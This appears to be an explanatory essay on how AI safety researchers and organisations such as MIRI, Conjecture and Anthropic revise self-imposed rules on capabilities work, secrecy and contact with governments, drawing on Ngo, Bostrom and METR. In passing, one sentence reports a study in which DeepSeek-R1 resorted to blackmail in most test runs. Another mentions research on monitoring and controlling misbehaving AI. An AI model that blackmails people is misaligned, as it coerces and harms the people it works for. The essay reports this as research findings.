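# How AI safety workers and organizations revise their own rules when circumstances change

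## Three rules in AI safety work and the reasons for them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field have often bound themselves by rules, deciding in advance how to act in a type of situation instead of weighing each case separately. Some researchers avoid capabilities work, which is research or engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on their safety. Some share ideas they think are dangerous with only a few trusted colleagues, or with no one. And some, mainly in the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, declined to talk with governments about the very powerful systems that might be built. Each rule depends on premises, the beliefs about the world that justify it, and these can become outdated. But a rule does little to constrain people who drop it whenever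 it is inconvenient, so those who hold these rules need a way to change them that takes deliberate effort.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat met this problem in 1939. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the reaction, saw that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought it likely that German scientists were working on a bomb, so he broke his vow and confided in colleagues, which on their account started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat that led him to break the vow, and had underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He therefore left the Manhattan Project, the American-led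 programme that built the weapon.

An AI safety researcher can end up in a similar position. Suppose that in 2020 she worked out a training method that would make language models far more capable, and told nobody because she thought few others had seen it. By late 2026, the method may be routine inside every large AI company, in which case her silence hides it only from people who might study its dangers. It may also be that nobody else has found it, and her silence still works as she intended. She can't easily find out which is true, because asking others about the method would reveal it.

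### What each rule assumes

The rule against capabilities work comes from a worry about order. If very powerful systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them, a person who fears that outcome should not help them arrive sooner. In the essay *What just happened?* (2026), a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 sums up the field's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Staying out of capabilities work is the plainest way for one person to follow that plan. It makes sense if these statements are true:

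- A researcher can tell beforehand whether a project will mainly add power or mainly add safety.
- If she declines the work, nobody else does it at about the same time.
- Slower progress now leaves more time for safety research, with no sudden catch-up later.
- Safety research can get somewhere useful without the most capable models.

People have disputed all four statements. Some researchers, for instance, argued against the statement about slower progress on the grounds that delay builds up an "overhang", a stock of unused chips or easy improvements that later developers would exploit all at once. The essayist answers that earlier work normally lets people do more later, and that safety researchers had found an overhang argument for speeding up almost every input to AI.

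The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for the rule on private ideas. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. He leaves aside falsehoods, though they also do harm. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible is enough to start others working on it.

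Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which matters a good deal for anyone tempted to say "but it's already public". An adversary who wants to do harm has countless methods to search through. Someone who points at the most potent ones shortens the search, even if every fact involved sits in a library. Yet he warns too that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. So the premises of the privacy rule are more numerous than "it is a secret":

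- Few people know the idea, or few have noticed how potent it is.
- Those who would misuse it will not soon find it by themselves.
- Keeping quiet attracts less notice than talking.
- People who could build a defence can learn of the idea privately, or do not need it.

The case for staying away from governments rested on a guess about how officials would behave once they understood. A minister or general who grasped how powerful AI might become could pour money into it, or treat it as a contest with a rival state, and either reaction would leave less time for safety work. Some people also doubted that a warning would survive the trip: an official might hear "this technology is immensely powerful" and miss the part about losing control of it. Put as statements:

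- Officials do not yet take advanced AI seriously and will not soon do so unprompted.
- If they did, they would respond by racing.
- Safety researchers who talked to them could not do much to steer that response.

The statement about official indifference no longer describes the United States. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, published by The Indian Express, reported that President Donald Trump disagreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Silence cannot keep a president unaware of a subject he already argues about in public. Trump's reaction fits the fear of racing, though one president's remarks are weak evidence of how governments in general respond to private advice. One premise of the third rule has therefore failed and another may well still hold, so a person who held the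 rule has to ask whether what remains is enough to justify it.

### Why people prefer a rule to a fresh calculation

Without rules, people would have to estimate each time whether taking a job or publishing a result does more good than harm. That means comparing how the future of AI would go with and without the act, and nobody can check the answer. In *What just happened?* the essayist argues that there are so many possible futures that a person can nearly always find one in which the convenient choice looks right. Outside incentives, or just a strong wish to have an impact, then determine which future the person focuses on. He thinks this happened on a large scale inside AI companies. His essay is one participant's history, not a measurement, and he declines to claim that speeding up AI has been bad for the world on balance. But the mechanism he describes is familiar and does not depend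 on his verdict about particular people.

A rule lets people make a decision earlier, when they are calmer. Colleagues can also see whether someone is following a rule, which they can't do with a private calculation. The drawback is that someone following a rule will sometimes refuse to do something that would have helped.

A further reason holds even if everybody is honest and nobody is under pressure. Bostrom and colleagues call it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people who want only the common good can each take some step alone, such as publishing an idea. Each acts if she estimates the step's value to be above zero, but these estimates contain random errors. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one person mistakenly judges it beneficial, which is more likely in a larger group.

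Let the true value of publishing be −1, and let each person's error follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person wrongly sees a positive value with probability 0.159. For N people who judge independently, the probability that at least one does so is

$$P = 1 - 0.841^N.$$

That comes to 16 percent for one person, 29 percent for two, almost exactly 50 percent for four and 82 percent for ten. The harm comes from letting the highest estimate decide, even though nobody in the example is reckless or biased.

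One remedy is for each person to act only if their estimate of a step's value exceeds some threshold above zero. If the true values of such steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold should be 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. With four people, this cuts the chance that someone takes the harmful step worth −1 from about 50 percent to about 9 percent, while a good step worth +1 would still go ahead about 94 percent of the time. A flat rule of silence is much cruder, since it amounts to a threshold that no estimate can pass. But people can follow it without knowing how many others share the secret and without talking to them, which is useful when talking is the hazard.

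The model assumes that people's errors are independent. Researchers who read the same forums and trained under the same people probably make similar mistakes, in which case a tenth person adds less risk than the formula implies. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that past experience does not clearly favour conforming to the group. They also point out the opposite problem, which is that when something needs everybody's cooperation, one person can spoil it, so the most pessimistic member decides and the group can end up too cautious.

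If ten people keep the same secret and each decides alone whether to stay silent, the first to speak will tend to be the one who most underestimates the danger. This is a problem for anyone who wants to change a rule.

### How fast the premises have moved

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three hours on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about twelve hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Horizons used to double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* interprets METR's 2026 update as showing a doubling about every three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth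 a year. A horizon on software tasks doesn't measure danger, but anyone who based a rule in the summer of 2025 on what models could not do had reason to review it by spring 2026.

Sometimes the estimate changes sign. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the same group took an estimated 18 percent less time in a later trial. The interval around the newer figure runs from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, so it does not exclude a slowdown, and programmers newly recruited for the later trial saved only an estimated 4 percent. METR also suspected that the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most had dropped out of the experiment. The premise that AI does not speed up skilled programmers was defensible in mid-2025 and doubtful by the next winter,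 although no single result had refuted it.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported. Overall, METR judged that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called this estimate very uncertain. The same article lists reasons to expect a lower number: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually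 slow.

Even specialists had expected less acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

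Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second concern is a standard example of an information hazard and may be entirely sincere. But withholding the details also serves the company's commercial interest, and readers cannot weigh the two motives without the material Anthropic withheld. This rule of secrecy makes it harder to test the premises of every other rule that depends on the pace of AI.

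Faster progress also pushes the premises in different directions. Keeping a method secret gains less time if AI-assisted competitors will rediscover it within months, which weakens the case for silence. But a leaked hint has a larger effect than it used to. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to finish it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions as a result. The researcher with the secret from 2020 could take faster progress as a reason either to speak or to stay silent. She would have to estimate how likely rediscovery is without her hint, and how much sooner it would come with it.

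### Revision, exception and drift

Arguments about broken promises often go wrong because people confuse different ways of departing from a rule. A revision is a deliberate change to the rule for all later cases. An exception is a single departure that leaves the rule in force. Drift is the weakening of a rule through many small departures or redefinitions, without anyone deciding to change it.

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of its most capable, to improve future models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and said that the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This rule shows how revision, exception and drift differ. If Anthropic moved to 30 days for every later model, that would be a revision. If it let one model through on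 day five to fix an urgent security flaw but kept the 14-day wait for the next, that would be an exception. If engineers began to describe each new model as an update to an old one, so that the wait seldom applied, the rule would drift, and it might be impossible to say when it had ended.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from private research to public advocacy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Both organizations announced these revisions, so critics could challenge specific decisions. By contrast, *What just happened?* describes a gradual erosion of the boundary between alignment and capabilities research, project by project, in which each step had its own justification and colleagues were reluctant to challenge one another.

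A person deciding whether to revise a rule can make two opposite mistakes. She can keep a rule whose premises no longer hold, for example by staying silent about a method that every competitor already uses, or by refusing to brief officials who are writing AI policy with or without her. She can also drop a rule whose premises still hold because a rival seems to be ahead, she has a job offer, or she has grown tired of the rule. It is hard for her to tell whether she has good reason to revise the rule or is making excuses, because in either case she will say that circumstances have changed.

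The mistakes are not equally harmful, and how they compare depends on the rule. A researcher who keeps a secret too long can still publish it later, but publishing too early cannot be undone, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when a step is irreversible. This supports requiring strong reasons before giving up secrecy. It gives much less support to staying away from governments, because a law that officials draft without competent advice may be about as hard to undo as a bad first briefing.

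## How the rule against capabilities work weakened

Over about a decade, people who had set out to make AI safe built many of the systems that made it powerful. They usually had a safety reason for each step, and AI safety researchers never agreed to drop the rule against capabilities work. The fullest history of this is *What just happened?*, which Richard Ngo had posted by late August 2026. Ngo started at DeepMind in 2018 and later joined OpenAI, so he saw part of this himself. For the rest, he relies on colleagues' recollections and two recent books about the AI companies. He is angry, partly at himself. While writing, he found that he had once voted down a post about criticism of AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

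The rule was loose from the start. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Ngo thinks that comparing a project's benefit to safety with its contribution to capabilities was only a background concern there. This comparison became central as the field absorbed ideas from effective altruism, a movement that judges actions largely by their expected consequences. By then, the rule in practice was to help alignment more than capabilities, and researchers could follow it only by estimating both effects for every project.

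### Safety methods that needed stronger models

Around 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were working on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed combining many systems that each imitate a person into a more capable one. His colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed having AIs debate in front of a human judge. But the researchers began with a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and training pushes the main model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. They first used RLHF to teach simulated agents simple behaviours, then applied it to language models, and eventually to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

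Weak language models made poor subjects for this research. Irving recalled that the team struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to make them stronger. In 2019, Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the effort to scale up GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

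The research then fed into products. In 2021 the OpenAI researcher John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, arguing that models that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A colleague on the reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad reason. ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code and also used techniques from InstructGPT.

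DeepMind and Anthropic did similar work. Irving moved to DeepMind, where in 2020 he helped start work on Gopher, its first large language model, and later led work on Sparrow, a dialogue system trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said afterwards that a real chatbot needed RLHF. For its first paper, Anthropic built a general language assistant so it would have a system to train to be helpful, honest and harmless.

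The distinction between safety and capabilities work could blur without anyone lying. An assistant that ignores instructions is both misaligned and hard to sell, so a method that corrects this fault helps safety researchers and the sales department equally. The justifications for counting work as safety research also became less direct. Christiano's early proposals directly addressed how to supervise very capable systems. RLHF was preparation for such proposals, and Amodei argued for larger models partly because they would help with work like RLHF. Anyone who accepted all of these justifications could count training a much larger model as alignment work. But according to Ngo, the research that RLHF was supposed to lead to has mostly not happened.

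People also told themselves that someone else would do the work if they refused. Safety researchers helped build all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022, so that person was often another safety researcher with the same reasoning.

Those who did hold back were worse off for it. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit describes a retreat in early 2023 where his research group in Prague discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on and building software to help models act on their own. Both looked like easy ways to raise capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. It received almost no credit for this, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a group withheld a good idea or never had it. The group also had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown since 2026.

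### The overhang argument

Someone who worried about speeding up AI could still conclude that moving faster was safer. Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year, whatever AI companies do. A developer that uses every available chip from the start can grow only as fast as the supply, so it takes four years to reach sixteen times its original scale. A developer that waits four years finds sixteen times as many chips available and might cover the same range in one year. Waiting would then delay the larger system by about a year, but people would have one year to study the systems in between instead of four.

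A commenter on Ngo's essay defends the argument by saying that what matters is how quickly capabilities rise once AI is close to dangerous, because both politics and safety research become easier when such systems are available. Christiano defended RLHF with similar reasoning. In passages that Ngo quotes, he wrote that avoiding it would cause people to underestimate AI for longer and then move faster once they noticed their mistake. He also thought the world would be significantly better off if training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

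The argument fails if early progress brings in more chips. In the example above, if investors respond to the first developer's success by quadrupling the chip supply each year, the supply reaches sixteen times its original size in two years, which halves the time for study. Something like this seems to have happened. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital than the world invests in oil and gas production. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing that Altman was sincere when he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

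Using up spare hardware early would also not prevent a leap in capabilities driven by software, which might happen on existing chips if AI systems can take over AI research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Ngo doubts that software alone will produce such a leap, but he argues that people who expect one can no longer defend past acceleration as a way of reducing the hardware overhang.

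### Whether the research was worth its side effects

Christiano has also argued that RLHF did little to speed AI up, since ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to copy examples of good dialogue. Ngo responds that OpenAI found raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion that, on his reading, had already learned from such examples. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to him that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on raters' preferences, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Even allowing for that, RLHF seems to have made models much easier to use. But we can't tell from the ratings how many people would have started using a ChatGPT trained without it.

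Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gives a broader defence in the comments under Ngo's essay. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more commercially valuable, but considers this more or less inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also thinks starting with RLHF was sound scientific practice, because researchers can't tell whether debate adds anything until they know what the simple method achieves. In retrospect he finds the overhang arguments bad or half-baked, but he thinks today's systems could easily have turned out worse. For instance, they might not reason in text that people can read, or might be useless for tasks that are hard to score, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved.

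Marks says he would have made Christiano's choices, and that he would change his own policy if those choices had made things worse. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. Their disagreement depends on how AI would have developed without the research, which neither can show.

After a reader showed Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher and a severe critic of mainstream alignment work, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF, Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. He also retracted his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Neither correction changes the order of events, but both are reasons to trust Ngo's chronology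 more than his reading of other people's motives.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic said in 2023 that it existed largely because safety research has to involve frontier models. The same year, Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. In 2026 a researcher checked these claims against 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three surveys of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each work's central result depended on frontier capabilities, using a written scale the researcher had calibrated against hand classifications. It scored 477 works and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

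| Works | Frontier model not needed | Stronger models helped | Frontier model necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored works | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter, adjusted for age | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Works with a frontier company involved | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

The middle column covers research that stronger models improved but whose main finding also appeared in weaker ones. Subfields differ a lot. None of the 43 theoretical works needed a frontier model, and neither did 86.5 percent of the work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Stronger models helped with 62.5 percent of the work on evaluations, which test how models behave. Research on monitoring and controlling AI systems that might misbehave had the highest share of work that strictly required a frontier model, at 8.9 percent.

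These figures are descriptive, and citations measure attention better than usefulness. The figures also leave out research that companies keep to themselves, and Marks says he publishes less than he used to. In addition, a model below the frontier in 2025 might have been beyond anyone's reach in 2020. One study in the middle column found that DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of its main test runs. The scale counts DeepSeek-R1 as below the frontier, but nobody could have run that test before the model existed.

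So the comparison is better evidence about where a researcher needs to work than about whether the field benefits from stronger AI. The trend over time supports that reading. The share of work that didn't need frontier models fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, after capable chat models became available, and has barely changed since. Safety research seems to have gained a lot from one jump in capabilities, and a researcher can now do most of it with models slightly behind the leading companies' best.

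### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed that the company would stay behind the frontier, but people dispute whether it promised to. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that there is at least some evidence that early investors got the impression that Anthropic had made such a commitment. He adds that some of the company's public statements suggested reluctance to push the frontier, and that this reluctance plausibly won it credibility with investors and people concerned about safety. He does not name any investors, and he reports neither a written promise nor a denial by Anthropic.

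Carlsmith also says Anthropic took costly steps to hold back, and Ngo credits it with not releasing its model Claude before ChatGPT. Carlsmith takes these steps as a sign that the company's reluctance was sincere, even though it didn't last. He thinks benefiting from a sincere intention that later changes is different from breaking a promise. If Anthropic did make a commitment and break it, he would count that against its future safety commitments. His account is second-hand, and he was about to start work at the company, but he doesn't claim to have settled the question in its favour.

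Ngo's criticism holds even if there was no promise. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company changed course. Ngo notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the change and suspects that the change was too gradual for anyone to react. If so, Anthropic drifted, and the lack of a clear public statement at the start made the drift hard to challenge.

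### Carlsmith's decision to join

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems will seek power. He left for Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He believes that parts of the safety community were once too purist about research that might accelerate capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. He joined mainly because he thinks frontier companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as sharing evidence of danger from their own models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judges that this outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but he concedes that a fair comparison would have to include what its staff would do instead.

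He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to develop superintelligence with present knowledge. He also thinks his own job might matter little, because most of the danger may come from systems that disobey the document, however well he and his colleagues write it. He distrusts any case for Anthropic that depends on the company sacrificing a large part of its business.

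Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, the company agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his work there. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, and says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, since someone who assesses Claude's character could lose a great deal of money by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged some risk of distorted incentives.

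He doesn't say that he ever followed a strict rule against working at such companies, so his post is not evidence that a believer in the rule changed his mind. But he wrote down his reasons and what would make him leave before he had colleagues and a salary that could bias his judgment, which few of the people in Ngo's history did. His plan is weak because he alone will judge whether to leave, and he set no date for reconsidering the question.

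### Whether a narrower rule would have lasted

Ngo tried for some time to repair the distinction between alignment and capabilities, then abandoned the attempt. He instead wants people to choose as if they were choosing for many others too, so that no one treats their own contribution to the race as negligible. He also wants them to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to say so when those beliefs change or turn out to be false. He thinks they should sometimes be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

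The advice to choose as if deciding for many people gives little guidance by itself. One commenter imagined everyone who fears AI leaving the AI companies at once and concluded that the remaining developers would be less careful. Marks has a more practical objection to any strict boundary around capabilities work, because alignment research constantly runs into questions about capabilities. He thinks people who cautiously avoid those questions do worse science.

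The original rule assumed that researchers can tell beforehand whether a project will mainly make AI more capable or safer, and of the rule's premises, this one failed most clearly. This was possible for a theorem or the training of GPT-3, but not for RLHF. The same difficulty now arises with AI systems that do alignment research, since they would probably be good at capabilities research too. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building such systems among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes.

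The premise that refusing would make a difference was often false for one person acting alone, though it might have been true for a group. If safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all refused to scale up language models, Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory would still have continued, but probably more slowly. The premise that slower progress leaves more time for safety has held up against the overhang argument better than many people expected, although Carlsmith still counts overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire in a later essay. The comparison of published research suggests that people can usually do useful safety work without the most capable models.

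These surviving premises would support a narrower rule against training or releasing a model more capable than those already available, even to study its safety. That rule would have prohibited the scaling of GPT-3 while allowing theory, interpretability and early experiments with RLHF. Colleagues could have checked whether people were following it, because the size of a training run is much easier to observe than a researcher's motives. But WebGPT could still have been allowed as a safety project, since it added browsing to an existing kind of model.

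A further clause could require safety researchers to leave alone any fault that a company will pay to fix anyway. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Raemon argues that fixing such faults early gains no time, because companies will eventually notice them and there will be about as much time to respond afterwards. Another commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it long before it is obvious enough for the world to pause. The clause is therefore weaker than it looks, though it would have ruled out WebGPT.

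Even the narrower rule would not have stopped Amodei, who thought larger models were good for safety research and had no reason to accept the rule. Christiano's reported opposition did not stop him either. But if such a rule had been in place, OpenAI's safety researchers would have had to reject it openly to scale up GPT-3, and their colleagues could then have argued with them about that decision.

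## How the rules on secrecy and government contact were changed

People changed the rules on secrecy and government contact more openly than the rule against capabilities work, which mostly faded without an announcement. MIRI is the clearest case. Its leaders explained their reasons in 2018, when they stopped publishing most of their research, and again in early 2024, when they made public campaigning their priority.

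MIRI had changed course before it adopted the secrecy policy in 2018. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He later decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, moved to mathematical research in 2013, and began a programme that relied more on engineers in 2017.

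### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under MIRI's policy, most results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, and his colleagues explained the reasons in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018).

MIRI's researchers were trying to resolve basic confusions, such as what it means for a system to optimize for something. Soares thought their insights might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes a result more trustworthy but no faster to compute. In that case, he thought MIRI should share them as widely as possible. But the insights might instead resemble probability theory, which can't sort photographs by itself but which people relied on to discover machine learning, and so could make AI more powerful.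 Because it is very hard to predict where an idea will lead, he preferred to delay sharing them, possibly for a very long time.

He also expected secrecy to speed up the research. A researcher who plans to publish has to ask whether an idea could help capabilities before she has finished thinking about it, and Soares reported that he and others flinched away from ideas for this reason. Researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The policy let them discuss ideas with colleagues first and consider publication later. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports.

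Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those observations in a few equations, and most scientists could wait for these instead of reading the notebooks.

The post also gave a condition that would weaken one of these reasons. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, was already close, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how companies built it. The danger of helping capabilities researchers would then matter less. Soares wouldn't rely on this argument because MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, but they could check the condition later.

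### What the policy cost

Soares expected MIRI's secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, outside scientists would give it less feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved money. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. MIRI adopted it in response to changed circumstances. By 2018 it had more money, and many other people were doing outreach, so it had less need to show its work.

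MIRI seems to have kept recruiting staff and raising money while it held back ideas. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three more research staff than at the 2017 fundraiser and forecast further hires. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019 because of major donations in 2020 and 2021 and its smaller research ambitions. But MIRI already had a reputation and loyal donors. Kulveit's group in Prague, which also held back ideas, had more trouble raising money.

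The loss of outside criticism is harder to measure. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Secrecy may not have contributed, since ambitious research often fails even when it is published. But outsiders can't examine unpublished work to find out what went wrong, and another group may spend years on the same idea. Soares had listed duplicated effort among the drawbacks of waiting.

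### Conjecture's levels of disclosure

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London led by Connor Leahy, wrote down a procedure in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), whereas Soares had described a default without saying who could override it. The policy set three levels of disclosure. Staff could share secret information only with people on a written list, private information only with certain groups, and public information with anyone. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to every secret and private project.

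The company kept secrets from most of its own staff for an arithmetical reason. If each person keeps all the secrets with probability p, and people leak independently, then n people all keep them with probability

$$p^n.$$

Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people is 99 percent reliable, the chance that none of them fails is 74 percent. That chance falls to 21 percent if each person is 95 percent reliable, and to 4 percent at 90 percent.

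The rules for changing a project's level made it much easier to start a secret than to end one:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| New project to secret | Anyone can ask, and the coordinator must justify a refusal |
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private to public | Every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
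| Private or public to secret | The proposer must persuade the coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead |

This imbalance makes sense because nobody can take back a publication. But when Conjecture posted the policy, a reader noticed that requiring everyone's agreement makes a secret harder to release as more people know it. Suppose a release would be right, and each member independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to it. A project of three people would release the result 73 percent of the time and a project of ten only 35 percent, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

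Other readers worried about the coordinator. One predicted that projects would lose months waiting for a busy person to approve each new collaborator. Anonymous critics argued in 2023 that the policy concentrated power in Leahy, because only he could see all the company's work, and staff might not know whether that work was adding to the danger. They also pointed out that the company's leaders could change the policy at any time.

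The requirement to consult outsiders was the main check on those leaders. Conjecture suggested Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, in the version it posted for discussion, and said it was still asking people to take part. It also promised to write better guidelines on secrecy after some months of trial. The version on its website doesn't include the names or this promise, but both versions include a quarterly review by the whole staff.

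Conjecture hoped that other organizations would adopt similar policies. By 2023, it said, many had expressed support but none had publicly committed to one. When Conjecture later turned to building AI that reasons in humanlike steps, it withheld details of the plan, and outside researchers complained that they couldn't tell whether the idea was feasible.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he would become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI. The policy named a line of successors to the coordinator but had no provision for releasing secrets if the company closed. Taken literally, it would still require every member of a project, including people who left long ago, to agree before a secret could be released.

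### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI announced its new strategy in early 2024. Harlan Stewart briefly explained in its newsletter that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development. Malo Bourgon, who had just become chief executive, gave a longer explanation.

MIRI had grown pessimistic before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and spent the next two years looking for better plans. It thought that the rest of the field was mostly working on side issues or assuming the hardest problems away. The new models impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and those staff now found it more plausible that a company could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no new algorithms. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's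 researchers answered a poll on how soon they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, the mean was 14.6, and one researcher said 52.

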